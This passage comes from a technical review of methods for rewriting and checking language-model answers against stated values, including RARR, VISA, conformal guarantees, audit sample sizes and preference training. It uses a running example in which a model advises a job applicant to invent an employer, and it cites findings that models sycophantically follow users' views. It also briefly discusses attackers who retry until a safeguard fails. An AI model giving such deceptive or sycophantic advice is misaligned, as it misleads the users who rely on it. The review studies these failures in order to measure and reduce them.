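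Researchers who correct factual errors faced this problem earlier. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches the web for evidence about each claim in a text and revises the claims that the evidence contradicts. The paper measures attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence supports. Attribution alone is a poor goal, because an editor could get a perfect score by replacing the text with any web page it had found and citing that page as evidence.

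The group therefore also measured preservation:

preservation = intent × max(1 − distance ÷ length of the original, 0)

Intent is 1 if human raters judge that the revision completely preserves the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. A revision that changes the purpose therefore gets a preservation score of 0 however many words it keeps, and one that keeps the purpose still loses points for needless changes. The group combined attribution (A) and preservation (P) as 2AP ÷ (A + P), which is low if either is low.

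The table compares RARR with two earlier systems on answers to factual questions. All figures are percentages, and the last column combines attribution after revision with preservation.

| System | Attribution before and after | Intent preserved | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4, 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3, 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4, 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

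EFEC improved attribution more than RARR did, but often by reducing several sentences to one. EFEC was trained on single sentences, and neither of the older systems was designed to preserve the original text, so the comparison shows the trade-off between attribution and preservation better than it shows which system is best. Gao and colleagues also corrected 30 passages by hand until every sentence had support, and these still scored 88% for preservation, so thorough correction of ordinary factual errors doesn't have to remove much of the text.

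The group acknowledges that its measure heavily penalises necessary changes to a badly flawed draft. When the CV applicant asks for an invented job and the model's draft includes one, the right replacement shares almost nothing with the draft and would score close to 0.

The group also tested whether the revised texts still served their purpose, by prompting a model to extract the answer to the original question from each one. RARR's revisions raised accuracy by about 5% on factual questions, but all three systems lowered it by up to 2.6% on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. In one case, RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand, which made the text inconsistent. The same could happen in the CV case if the rewriter removed the invented job but left later advice about how to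 describe its clients.

*PURR* (2023) later simplified the preservation measure to edit distance alone, on the grounds that the automatic measures correlated strongly with human ratings. This takes much less work, but it can miss a short edit that reverses the meaning, which the intent rating helps to catch. Such edits matter more in advice, where one word can decide whether a recommendation is safe.

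### VISA: changing values while preserving facts

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate rewriter to change the values in a model's draft answers without changing the facts. They left the answering model unchanged because they had found that training models on mathematics, medicine or law also shifted the models' values, even though the material seemed neutral.

A value detector first scores the draft on Schwartz's ten values, the same ones that VIVALDI uses, from −1 for opposing a value to +1 for promoting it. The user describes the desired change in words, such as a request for a more cautious answer. A second model, the translator, converts this into a list of ten changes, Δv. The target is then

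target = clip(draft's values + Δv)

where clipping keeps every score between −1 and +1. A draft that scores 0.5 for security and needs an increase of 1 gets a target of 1, not 1.5. The rewriter reads the request, the draft and the target, and writes a new answer.

During training, the rewriter produces eight answers for each example, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. The reward is

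(cosine similarity between the answer's values and the target + 1) + entailment score

The entailment score measures entailment in both directions between the draft and the new answer. The cosine similarity between the new answer's value scores and the target depends on the balance among the ten values but not on their overall strength. If the target is 0.5 for both security and achievement and 0 for the other eight, an answer that scores 1 for both and 0 for the rest gets a perfect cosine, although the operator asked for something milder.

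The 45,442 training examples came from real conversations in which people had explained why they preferred one answer to another. A language model used these explanations to score the values in each answer. The researchers discarded the 15% of answers whose scores varied most between comparisons.

The paper compares a 4-billion-parameter rewriter built on Qwen3 with three larger models that received only prompts. The short prompt asked the model to match the target values and keep the original meaning. A longer one added detailed rules, and a third also asked the model to reason before rewriting. Each table cell gives consistency (the average entailment score), followed by cosine similarity to the target values.

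| Rewriter | Short prompt | Detailed rules | Rules and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.70 | 0.68, 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.61, 0.75 | 0.49, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.75 |

VISA scored 0.87 for consistency and 0.71 for value similarity. The untrained Qwen3 model scored 0.23 and 0.67, so nearly all the improvement from training was in consistency. GPT-4o mini with the short prompt came close to VISA on both measures without any special training. VISA's consistency varied less between answers, which may matter more to an operator than the small difference in averages.

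The published comparison leaves out the unedited draft. An unchanged copy would score close to 1 for consistency and might also do fairly well on value similarity. In the group's data, the values that a rewrite was not meant to change stayed the same more than half the time on average. Without the draft's score, it is hard to know how far any of these rewriters moved the answer towards its target.

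### What the consistency score misses

Longer instructions lowered consistency for all three prompted models, even though the detailed rules repeatedly required them to preserve facts and steps. This may be partly because the rules also required the models to present an important value as the reason the facts matter, for example by calling a feature "essential for your safety". The draft doesn't entail this added reason, so consistency can fall even when a model follows the rules exactly.

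Some rewriting did lose content from the original answer. In an example about prioritising tasks, GPT-4o added material about collective well-being and sustainable practices, and its rewrite scored 0.03 for consistency. VISA kept the original advice and scored 0.87. The example is far from typical, since GPT-4o's average was at least 0.65 with every prompt.

The main text appears to define forward consistency as the original entailing the rewrite, but the appendix defines it as the rewrite entailing the original. The published averages fit a formula that counts the forward score twice and the backward score once, so invented content counts double under the first definition and lost content under the second. A later table also gives, without explanation, a consistency of 0.76 instead of 0.87 for a rewriter with the same base model and training method.

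Chen and colleagues count a rewrite as a joint success if its values are within a distance of 0.8 from the target and its consistency is above 0.3. That consistency minimum is very low, and Gemini's average of 0.49 under the detailed rules would pass it easily. Even so, the best rewriter in this test, built on Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded only 65% of the time, up from 37% before training. Training made almost no difference to the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which succeeded about 16% of the time.

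In a human evaluation, VISA won 57.0% of 668 comparisons with other models' rewrites. This is useful evidence about rewriting quality, but the raters did not assess whether the answers helped users with their problems. High entailment doesn't show helpfulness either, because a rewrite that faithfully preserves a useless answer also scores very high.

VISA would be a poor choice for the CV draft, which contains advice that has to be removed. Its detailed prompt forbids changing the core advice. If the original recommends a particular share, the rewrite must still recommend it, presented as ambitious or careful depending on the target. The advice to list an invented job would likewise stay, perhaps in a kinder tone, and the entailment reward also discourages removing it. VISA suits a draft that has sound advice but the wrong emphasis.

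The rewriter can also help when the operator has no exact target. The group sampled targets, rewrote training data to fit each one, and looked for those that let a model learn mathematics with little change in its values. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.6%, almost the same as with ordinary training, while its values changed 43% less. The values test used only 60 questions, so it covers a narrow range of situations.

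### Accuracy before and after revision

If rewriting damaged a model's knowledge or reasoning, its accuracy on standard tests might fall. Bell and colleagues checked this for *Reflect* using GPT-4.1-mini and the constitution of twelve unusual principles. They used GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

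| Test | No principles | Draft with principles | After *Reflect* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 94.7% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| MMLU, 500 test questions | 87.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| MMLU, 285 development questions | 87.0% | 86.7% | 86.3% |

Accuracy on mathematics effectively stayed the same. On the larger MMLU sample it fell by 1.8 points, or nine questions, but the whole drop was already present in the drafts, and revising them did not change the total. Adding the principles to the prompt may have slightly reduced accuracy, or the difference may be chance.

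Revision can change which answers are correct while barely changing the total. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked individual answers from 29 open models through a second attempt. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers on GSM8K to 1,216 because revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong.

Let A be the share of first answers that are correct, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

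(1 − A) × R − A × H

Revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points. It corrected about 35% of the model's wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones, but only 17.4% of the first answers were correct. At the same rates, a model that started with 80% correct would lose about 8 points. A model that started with 95% correct and fixed 35% of its mistakes would improve only if revision spoiled fewer than about 1.8% of its correct answers.

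Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. A separate BoolQ comparison tested five ways to ask for a revision, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral request lowered it least, and more forceful requests to change the answer lowered it more.

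These tests are weak evidence of whether advice remains useful. A multiple-choice question checks only one letter, so a rewrite could remove the explanation, bury it in irrelevant history or make it harder to understand without lowering the score. The rewrite for the student who asked about taking notes removed most of the instructions, but an MMLU score wouldn't reflect that. Useful advice has to help a particular person do something, and usually more than one answer can do that.

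The best way to measure the loss would be to rewrite already acceptable drafts and ask people whether the new answers were more or less helpful. Manoranjan's group ran a similar test on reframed requests, but used a model as the judge. For benign requests, the average effect on helpfulness was close to zero, but nearly a third of users would have needlessly received a worse answer.

### Ways to limit the loss

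The most direct way to preserve the original answer is to change only the passage that causes the conflict. In RARR, one model checks whether the evidence disagrees with the text, and if it does, an editing model identifies the words at fault before writing a new version. Of the factual answers that already had nearly perfect support, RARR left 90% unchanged.

When Gao's group removed the check for disagreement, the share of the text that survived on those factual questions fell from 89.6% to 82.6%, measured by edit distance alone. An automatic measure of attribution also fell, from 54.9% to 50.6%, so the extra edits damaged the text without making it better supported. In one example, the system changed a correct-looking explanation of how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef because it had found a page about invasive species in general.

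RARR also rejects edits that exceed 50 characters or half the length of the original. This limit would block the truthful CV edit, which changes about 120 characters. An operator who wants a limit should base it on the length of the flagged passage and leave room for a useful replacement.

Giving a model editing tools doesn't guarantee small edits. Laban and colleagues had models make a change to a document and then reverse it. The three best models scored 94 to 97% after one such pair, but lost about 25% of the content on average after 20 edits. Four models that also received tools for reading and writing files and running code did about 6 points worse at the end. They often wrote out new files instead of making targeted changes.

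The documents were much longer than most chat answers, and other files in the prompt could distract the models. Revising a short answer once should do less damage, but the result is a good reason not to trust a rewriter to copy everything correctly. A safer system would ask the rewriter only for new wording for the flagged sentence and use ordinary software to insert it into the draft. The whole answer would still need a final check to catch later sentences that depend on the old one.

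Operators can also name the content that must stay, though the evidence that this helps is weak. VISA's short prompt told models to keep the key meaning, and GPT-4o mini followed it well, but VISA did not test the same prompt without that instruction. In the note-taking example, the critique asked for the useful content to stay, and the revision still removed most of it. Specific instructions are probably better than general ones because a judge can check afterwards whether they were followed. For the CV, the instructions would be to keep the advice on skills, job order and brief wording.

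Separate scores for correction, preservation and helpfulness make losses easier to detect. Ji and colleagues scored helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so they could see that Aligner made Llama 2 70B's answers less helpful on one set of questions. Rewarding preservation during training also seems to improve it. Chen's group compared four ways of training Llama 3.1 8B as a rewriter. Ordinary training on examples gave a consistency of 0.18, two methods that learn from preferred answers gave about 0.40, and VISA's entailment reward gave 0.82. The methods differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

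Adding the scores together can hide a loss of content. Under VISA's reward, an answer with a value similarity of 0.9 and an entailment score of 0.3 does as well as one that scores 0.6 on both. It makes more sense to consider only replacements that remove the conflict and keep the good content, then choose the most helpful of them.

Another protection is to keep the draft when revising it would not help. Zhang compared keeping every first answer, revising every answer, and using a trained classifier to decide from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it. These three cases show how much the best choice varies:

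| Model and test | Keep all | Revise all | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, yes-or-no questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Selection helped a great deal in the second case but missed every available gain in the third. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and they concern questions with known answers. Still, they show why an operator should compare selective revision with both simpler policies. If it were compared only with the drafts, most of Llama's improvement would seem to come from the classifier, when nearly all of it came from revision.

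Asking the model to think harder before revising isn't a reliable substitute. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports tests in which models could change their answers after seeing those of other models. Asking them to reflect first made them revise less, but didn't help them distinguish good changes from bad ones. A general instruction to reason step by step cut the rate of harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when all the other answers were wrong, but it also made models less likely to accept a useful correction.

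A system can also revise an answer and then choose between the two versions. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) does this for programs that reproduce a target image, keeping the first version whenever the correction is worse. Correcting the strongest first attempts made them worse on average, sometimes by adding shapes or distorting labels. The choice is relatively easy here because software can compare each result with the target image, whereas choosing between two pieces of advice still depends on a fallible judge.

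If no candidate is good enough and the draft still tells the applicant to lie, deleting the false sentence is better than keeping the draft. The system can then tell her that it has not yet answered her question about the gap.

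## What can be guaranteed

The experiments so far measured how often rewriting worked on particular test sets, but a guarantee has to cover answers that nobody has checked yet. Some guarantees apply to a judge's score for every answer the system gives. Others limit the failure rate across many future requests. Neither kind guarantees that the CV applicant's own answer will be honest and useful.

### Guarantees built into the procedure

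VIVALDI's acceptance rule guarantees that rewriting never lowers an answer's measured match with the target values, regardless of the user, the request or the quality of the rewriter.

The true match can still fall. Let T be the draft's true match and S its measured match, let T′ and S′ be the same quantities for the final answer, and suppose the judge is never wrong by more than η. Then

T′ ≥ S′ − η ≥ S − η ≥ T − 2η

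If the judge can mislabel two of the ten values, η is 0.2, and the true match could drop by 0.4 while the measured match stays the same. Further rounds don't increase this possible drop, because the final measured score is still at least as high as the draft's. But η is large when the judge and the rewriter make the same mistake, such as treating an invented job as a real achievement. The rule also doesn't protect anything the judge doesn't score, such as honesty, helpfulness or the correct drug dose.

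*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) contains a proof with a similar limit. A guardian model labels each request safe or harmful and passes its advice to the answering model. If the software forces a refusal whenever the label is "harmful", the system is exactly as safe as one that blocks those requests outright. Without a forced refusal, the added risk on a flagged request is at most the chance that the answering model ignores the advice. If the guardian flags a tenth of requests and the model ignores 2% of the flags, average risk rises by at most 0.2 percentage points. Both systems use the same guardian, so the proof does not limit the harm that both miss.

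*Anchored Decoding* (2026) offers a third guarantee, designed for copyright and defined relative to a reference model that the operator considers safe. The operator sets a budget K for the whole answer, and the method allocates it word by word. For every prompt, no answer can become more than e^K times as likely as it is from the reference model. With K = 2.3 the factor is about 10, so if the reference model gives dishonest advice once in 10,000 answers to a prompt, the system gives it at most once in 1,000. To use this method for stated values, the operator would first need a reference model that already follows them. A small K also keeps the system's answers close to that model's, including its weaknesses.

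### A limit from a calibration set

When no rule in the procedure can prevent a failure, an operator can still limit how often it happens. The usual tool is conformal prediction, which sets a threshold using examples that people have checked.

The operator collects requests like those the system will receive. For each one, people find the lowest strictness setting at which the output is acceptable and stays acceptable at every stricter setting. The operator sorts these settings from lowest to highest. With 99 requests and a 10% limit on errors, the system then uses the 90th. A new request from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so the chosen setting is strict enough for it with a probability of at least 90%. In general, with n requests and an error limit α, the system uses the setting in place

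(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This argument holds however the model works, but only if the new request is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A 1% limit also requires at least 99 old requests, and with only 99 the system has to use the strictest setting that any of them needed.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new requests, so the error rate can be higher with an unlucky calibration set or on a difficult subject. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of this research that exact guarantees for each kind of input are generally impossible with a finite sample.

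### Removing claims until the rest is correct

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the method to factual errors. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims. It then writes five more answers, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. The system deletes every claim that scores below the calibrated threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into the final answer. With a 20% error limit, at least 80% of the final answers should contain no false claim.

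The researchers labelled answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. On biographies, filtering removed around half the claims and raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On real search queries, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised that share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics, it removed a tenth of the claims and raised the share by a similar amount. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, and the filtered answer covered only the blues guitarist. The calibration sets had only 25 questions each, and the measured success rate varied between them with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

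The proof relies on an empty answer containing no false claims, so a strict enough threshold always works. The same reasoning applies to a rule against deception, since deleting the invented job makes the CV advice honest. It fails for a rule that requires something, such as referring medical questions to a doctor, because an empty answer breaks that rule. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything a model adds after the deletion, such as a truthful line about the CV gap. It covers the final text only if the merging step leaves every claim intact, which Mohri and Hashimoto assume it does.

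Deleting claims can leave the rest of an answer inconsistent, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution from which the model draws its answers instead of filtering finished text.

### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

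In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) keep answers whole and give the user several. The system draws answers one at a time and adds each to a set unless it seems poor or too similar to an earlier one. It stops when its confidence score for the set passes a threshold. Calibration chooses the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping together so that, for example, there is 95% confidence that at least 90% of future requests will get a set containing an acceptable answer.

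To test a combination of thresholds, the operator counts its failures on n calibration requests. If the true failure rate were exactly the limit ε, the chance of seeing that few failures would be

P[Binomial(n, ε) ≤ observed failures]

The method accepts a combination only if this chance is small enough after correcting for the number of combinations tested. If none passes, the method returns nothing rather than a combination with a weaker guarantee.

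The group tested the method on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per request. The failure rates stayed within their limits on average. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples.

The guarantee covers the set, not any one answer in it. A set of four answers about a CV could satisfy it even if three told the applicant to lie, and she would have to work out which one to trust. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the link between such guarantees and what people need to make a decision is unclear. A system that shows one answer would need a separate guarantee for the step that picks it.

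The method can also select individual sentences, with a separate limit on the chance of including any wrong one. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if the check used during calibration rejects many good answers, as long as it never passes an unacceptable one. This would suit a strict judge of honesty, but the judges tested on stated values both reject good answers and pass unacceptable ones.

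### Extensions to safety and values

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply a similar idea to safety. A guardrail model scores each claim as the answering model writes it. If the score shows too much risk, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again. They prove that the resulting answers follow the same distribution as drawing whole answers and discarding those the guardrail rejects, while repeating much less work.

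The proof assumes that a risky beginning always makes the whole answer risky, which isn't always true of advice. For example, "You could list freelance work for those months" looks dishonest until the next sentence adds "if you did any", but the system may delete the first sentence before the model can write the second. The proof also doesn't cover the step that disturbs the model's stored internal state when the model keeps producing unsafe claims.

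A separate theorem gives an upper limit on risk, calculated from a calibration set. If the guardrail assigned zero risk to all 299 calibration answers, the limit would be just under 1% at 95% confidence. But Kang and colleagues define risk as 1 minus the guardrail's own probability that the answer is safe. If the guardrail fails to detect invented jobs, they don't increase this risk, so the limit will hold even though the advice is dishonest.

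*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) describes a method for deciding which answers to accept. The method learns to predict whether an output meets a criterion, such as agreement with human preferences, then sets a threshold for selecting outputs, with a guarantee for those it selects. A smaller model can pass the remaining requests to a stronger one.

How much the system must withhold has a simple lower limit. Suppose a share μ of answers are bad and the operator wants at most a share α of the answers shown to be bad. If the system shows a share p of all answers, then even with a perfect judge

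μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

because the bad answers are either among those shown or among those withheld. Rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

With μ = 20% and α = 5%, the system has to withhold at least 15.8% of answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this formula to check whether a target is realistic before calibrating. His experiments cover tasks with checkable answers, such as extracting names from text, but the same arithmetic applies to a rule about honesty. If 20% of an operator's drafts fail, improving the rewriter will help more than using a more sophisticated bound.

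### Staying within a safety budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, for a system called InferenceGuard. The paper treats writing as a constrained decision process, in which the state is the prompt and the words written so far, and each action adds another word. A model assigns penalties to unsafe words as they appear, and the total penalty must not exceed a limit d.

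Limiting only the average charge would allow half the answers to cost nothing and the other half to cost twice the budget. The researchers therefore add the remaining budget, z, to the state. Ignoring a factor that can change the weight of later costs, it starts at d and changes by

new z = old z − cost of the latest word

Charges are never negative, so an answer that has exceeded its budget can't recover. The method then gives the whole task an infinite penalty whenever z reaches 0.

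The theorem states that if an optimal way of choosing words exists and has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely (with probability 1). This is because exceeding the budget has infinite cost, so any positive probability of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite.

An operator can't rely on this for a real system, because the search only approximates the optimum. It replaces an infinite penalty with a large finite one, draws a limited number of continuations, and may use a small trained model to predict whether each will end within the budget. If every continuation it draws is unsafe, it can't return a safe one. In tests, 91.04% of answers based on Alpaca 7B stayed within the budget, compared with 100% of those based on Beaver 7B, which already had safety training.

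"Safe" here means that the cost model assigned a cost of no more than 10. The researchers name only one cost model, so the same model apparently guided the search and scored the results. A cost model trained to recognise harmful content might assign no cost to an invented consulting job. The limit can also favour answers that say less. One competing method stayed within it mostly by giving very short answers, and it scored poorly for helpfulness.

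*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It uses a small calibration set to choose how heavily to penalise unsafe outputs, then adds that penalty to existing methods. The version that guides individual words is a heuristic without an exact guarantee. The best results came from using the penalty in best-of-N.

### Limiting what the user loses

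None of these proofs limits the loss of helpfulness, but a crude limit can be calculated without a judge of helpfulness. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and the system changes a share q of its answers, average helpfulness can fall by at most q, because unchanged answers lose nothing. If a judge flags 67 of 1,000 drafts for rewriting, average helpfulness can therefore fall by at most 0.067, even if every rewrite is useless.

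The operator can tighten this limit by changing fewer answers. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to keep an existing system's decisions as often as possible while limiting violations. It proves that, if the risks are known, the best policy switches to a fallback in the cases where this most reduces the chance of a violation.

Suppose 1,000 requests consist of 100 about medicine, where 40% of drafts violate a value; 200 about job applications, where 10% do; and 700 others, where 1% do. That makes 67 violations, or 6.7%. If the fallback never violates a value, using it for all the medical requests leaves 27 violations, or 2.7%, and changes only 10% of answers. Getting below 3% by choosing requests at random would require changing about 55% of answers.

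In practice, the system has to estimate the risks and calibrate the switching point. Joshi and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate stays within the limit if requests are exchangeable and the fallback never causes a violation. For a fallback that can cause violations, they prove only that any excess over the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n) ÷ n. This result requires stronger conditions, including that higher scores identify requests where switching helps.

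This limits how many answers are changed but not how much each one changes, because a bare refusal and a careful edit each count as one change. People have to check the rewrites to limit how much content is lost.

### Auditing 299 rewrites

The simplest guarantee about a finished system comes from a random sample. Suppose an operator draws 299 rewrites independently and reviewers find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

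0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If 1% of rewrites failed, the chance of finding no failures in the sample would be just below 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that even less likely. The operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar rewrites fail. The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this system is safe. The procedure would wrongly pass a system with a 1% failure rate about one time in twenty.

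| Failures found | Rewrites needed for "under 1%" at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 rewrites with no failures. The operator must choose the sample size in advance. Someone who finds a failure among 299 can't read another 174 and apply the second row, because that gives the system two chances to pass. Repeated audits also give it extra chances. A system with a 1% failure rate has about an even chance of passing at least one of fourteen fresh audits.

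If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, a clean sample that would otherwise show a failure rate under 1% shows only that the rate is under 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8). Several rewrites from one conversation aren't independent and should not count as separate cases.

An audit of rewrites also misses the bad drafts that the judge passed. To guarantee something about what users see, the operator has to sample from all the answers shown, including the unedited ones.

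### Separate limits on violations and lost content

To limit both violations and lost content, the operator needs to define each one. For the CV, a violation could be any advice to deceive, and lost content could be leaving out the advice on skills, job order or brief wording. Reviewers then record a separate verdict on each for every rewrite.

If none of 368 independent rewrites contains a violation, the violation rate is under 1% with 97.5% confidence. If at most 10 of them lose content, the loss rate is under 5% with the same confidence. Both limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence, because the chance that either fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing.

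What the system does when no rewrite passes affects the two limits differently:

| Fallback | Effect on violations | Effect on lost content |
|---|---|---|
| Show the draft | Keeps the violation | Loses nothing |
| Delete the conflicting part | Removes it if the judge found all of it | Keeps the rest, but may leave the question unanswered |
| Refuse without explanation | Satisfies a rule against deception, but can break a rule that requires help | Loses everything |
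| Pass the request to a stronger model or a person | Depends on who answers | Depends on whether they keep the draft |

Refusals can make the limit on violations easy to meet but the limit on lost content impossible to meet. Suppose 20% of rewrites contain a violation, and at most 1% of the answers shown may contain one. By Kotte's formula, the system has to withhold at least 19.2% of rewrites, even with a perfect judge. If it refuses in all these cases, it far exceeds a 5% limit on lost content. The system can meet both limits this way only if fewer than about 6% of rewrites contain a violation.

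One overall limit can also hide a serious problem in a small group of requests. If 20 of 1,000 answers concern medicine and 10 of those are dangerous, the overall rate is 1% but half the medical answers are dangerous. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this problem in AI agents that use software tools. An outside document may influence the text of an email but should never determine its recipient, so the method gives each kind of field its own threshold and risk budget. It pools the rarest kinds because they have too few examples to calibrate separately. An operator could set a separate limit for medical advice, but would need enough medical cases to audit, and 299 cases drawn from all subjects would not be enough.

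### Changed users

A sample supports a limit on the failure rate only for requests similar to those sampled. If 5% of requests later come from a new kind of user whose failure rate is unknown, a 1% limit on the other 95% allows an overall rate of up to 5.95%. Conversations are harder still because each message depends on the ones before it. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude such dialogue from their guarantee.

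Kotte tested systems calibrated on one dataset and used on another. When the model's basic error rate was above the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't fix these failures, although it helped when the data changed gradually. A monitor that received the correct result for every case correctly certified none of the 16 transfers. To use such a monitor for stated values, people would have to judge every answer, including the withheld ones.

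The guarantees built into a procedure do hold for new users. VIVALDI's score still can't fall, and the limit in *Anchored Decoding* applies to each prompt. But the judge or the safe model may work less well on the new users' requests, and the guarantee doesn't show when that happens.

### Adaptive attackers

An attacker looks for failures that rarely appear in a random sample. If an attack works on one try in 200, someone who makes a thousand independent tries has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker will do better by learning from each attempt, and can reuse whatever works. So even when the failure rate among ordinary users is under 1%, someone who keeps trying can still be almost certain to succeed.

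*Beyond Aggregate Risk* reports tests with adaptive attacks, transfers to other models and gradual changes in the data. Its separate thresholds stayed within their budgets more consistently than the other methods tested. This is useful evidence, but the formal guarantee applies only when requests are exchangeable or after recalibration, and an attacker can change tactics again after the operator recalibrates. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues leave to future work whether their theorem covers jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training.

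### Disagreement about the values

All the statistical limits depend on someone's judgment of which answers are acceptable. Bell's raters often disagreed about financial answers, so an audit by one of them would set an upper limit only on the rate of answers that this rater finds unacceptable.

The operator could have three people review each answer and count it as a failure if any of them objects. A sample with no failures would then support the limit under each person's standard. This is a fair test of a rule against dangerous doses, where a single objection deserves attention. Under a rule about respectful tone, however, nearly every answer could fail. Using a majority vote instead would bring back the disagreement between reviewers and make it harder to see.

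*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly objects to training models on average human preferences, because averaging hides legitimate differences between groups. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model should point out a conflict between values and change its position for a good reason, not because the user insists. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view and scored low on this kind of revision.

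Nearly everyone would reject an invented employer on the CV, but people may disagree about whether leaving the gap unexplained is deceptive. The operator has to settle that question in writing before the audit starts. Otherwise reviewers will decide it separately for each CV, and the failure rate will partly depend on which reviewer read which answer.

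## Training a model on its corrected answers

A system that rewrites its answers has to run the check and the rewrite on every request, even when the model has made the same mistake many times before. A developer who can train the model can instead save the accepted replacements and teach the model to write answers like them from the start. The CV applicant would then get honest advice in the first draft.

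Training a model on its corrected answers can save many tokens. On its twelve unusual principles, *Reflect* used about 3,000 more tokens per answer than a draft alone. At that rate, producing 1,664 revised answers for training takes about 6 million tokens. The developer saves that many after about 2,100 requests answered without revision, not counting the computation used for training. A developer who already runs *Reflect* already has revised answers to train on.

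Training should also produce fewer bad drafts, so fewer get past the judge. The judge described earlier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good drafts. If training cuts violations from 20 to 10 per 1,000 drafts, one bad answer reaches a user instead of two. But the judge still flags about 50 good drafts, so the share of rewrites that are unnecessary rises from 73% to 85%, and the developer may need a more lenient threshold. Values learned in training are also harder to change, because a new principle requires new examples and another training run.

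### Replacements alone or preference pairs

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the request x and the replacement y′. Training minimises

−ln π(y′ | x)

where π is the model's probability of writing the replacement. The draft plays no part. SHARD trains its models this way.

Preference training uses both texts, with the replacement as the preferred answer and the draft, y, as the rejected one. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

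−ln σ(β × [ln(π(y′ | x) ÷ π₀(y′ | x)) − ln(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))])

Here π₀ is the model before training, β controls how closely the model stays to π₀, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it falls even if the replacement becomes half as likely, provided the draft becomes less likely by a larger factor, such as a tenth as likely. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that DPO can lower the preferred answer's probability in this way, especially when the two answers barely differ, and describes a variant that penalises any such fall.

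A careful edit produces that kind of pair. In the CV case, the draft and the replacement are identical up to the false sentence, so the words before it cancel out of the DPO formula and have no effect on training. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) treats this similarity as an advantage. In its method, GPT-4 Turbo improves answers from Llama 3 8B with minimal changes, so the two versions differ mainly in what the revision improved.

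*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a set of preference pairs that failed. The developers suspected that the preferred and rejected answers were about equally good because most came from such capable models, so they deliberately made the rejected answers worse. These two approaches are compatible if DPO needs a clear difference in quality but not a large difference in wording, as when a correction removes a lie by changing a few words.

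### Reflect's fine-tuning experiment

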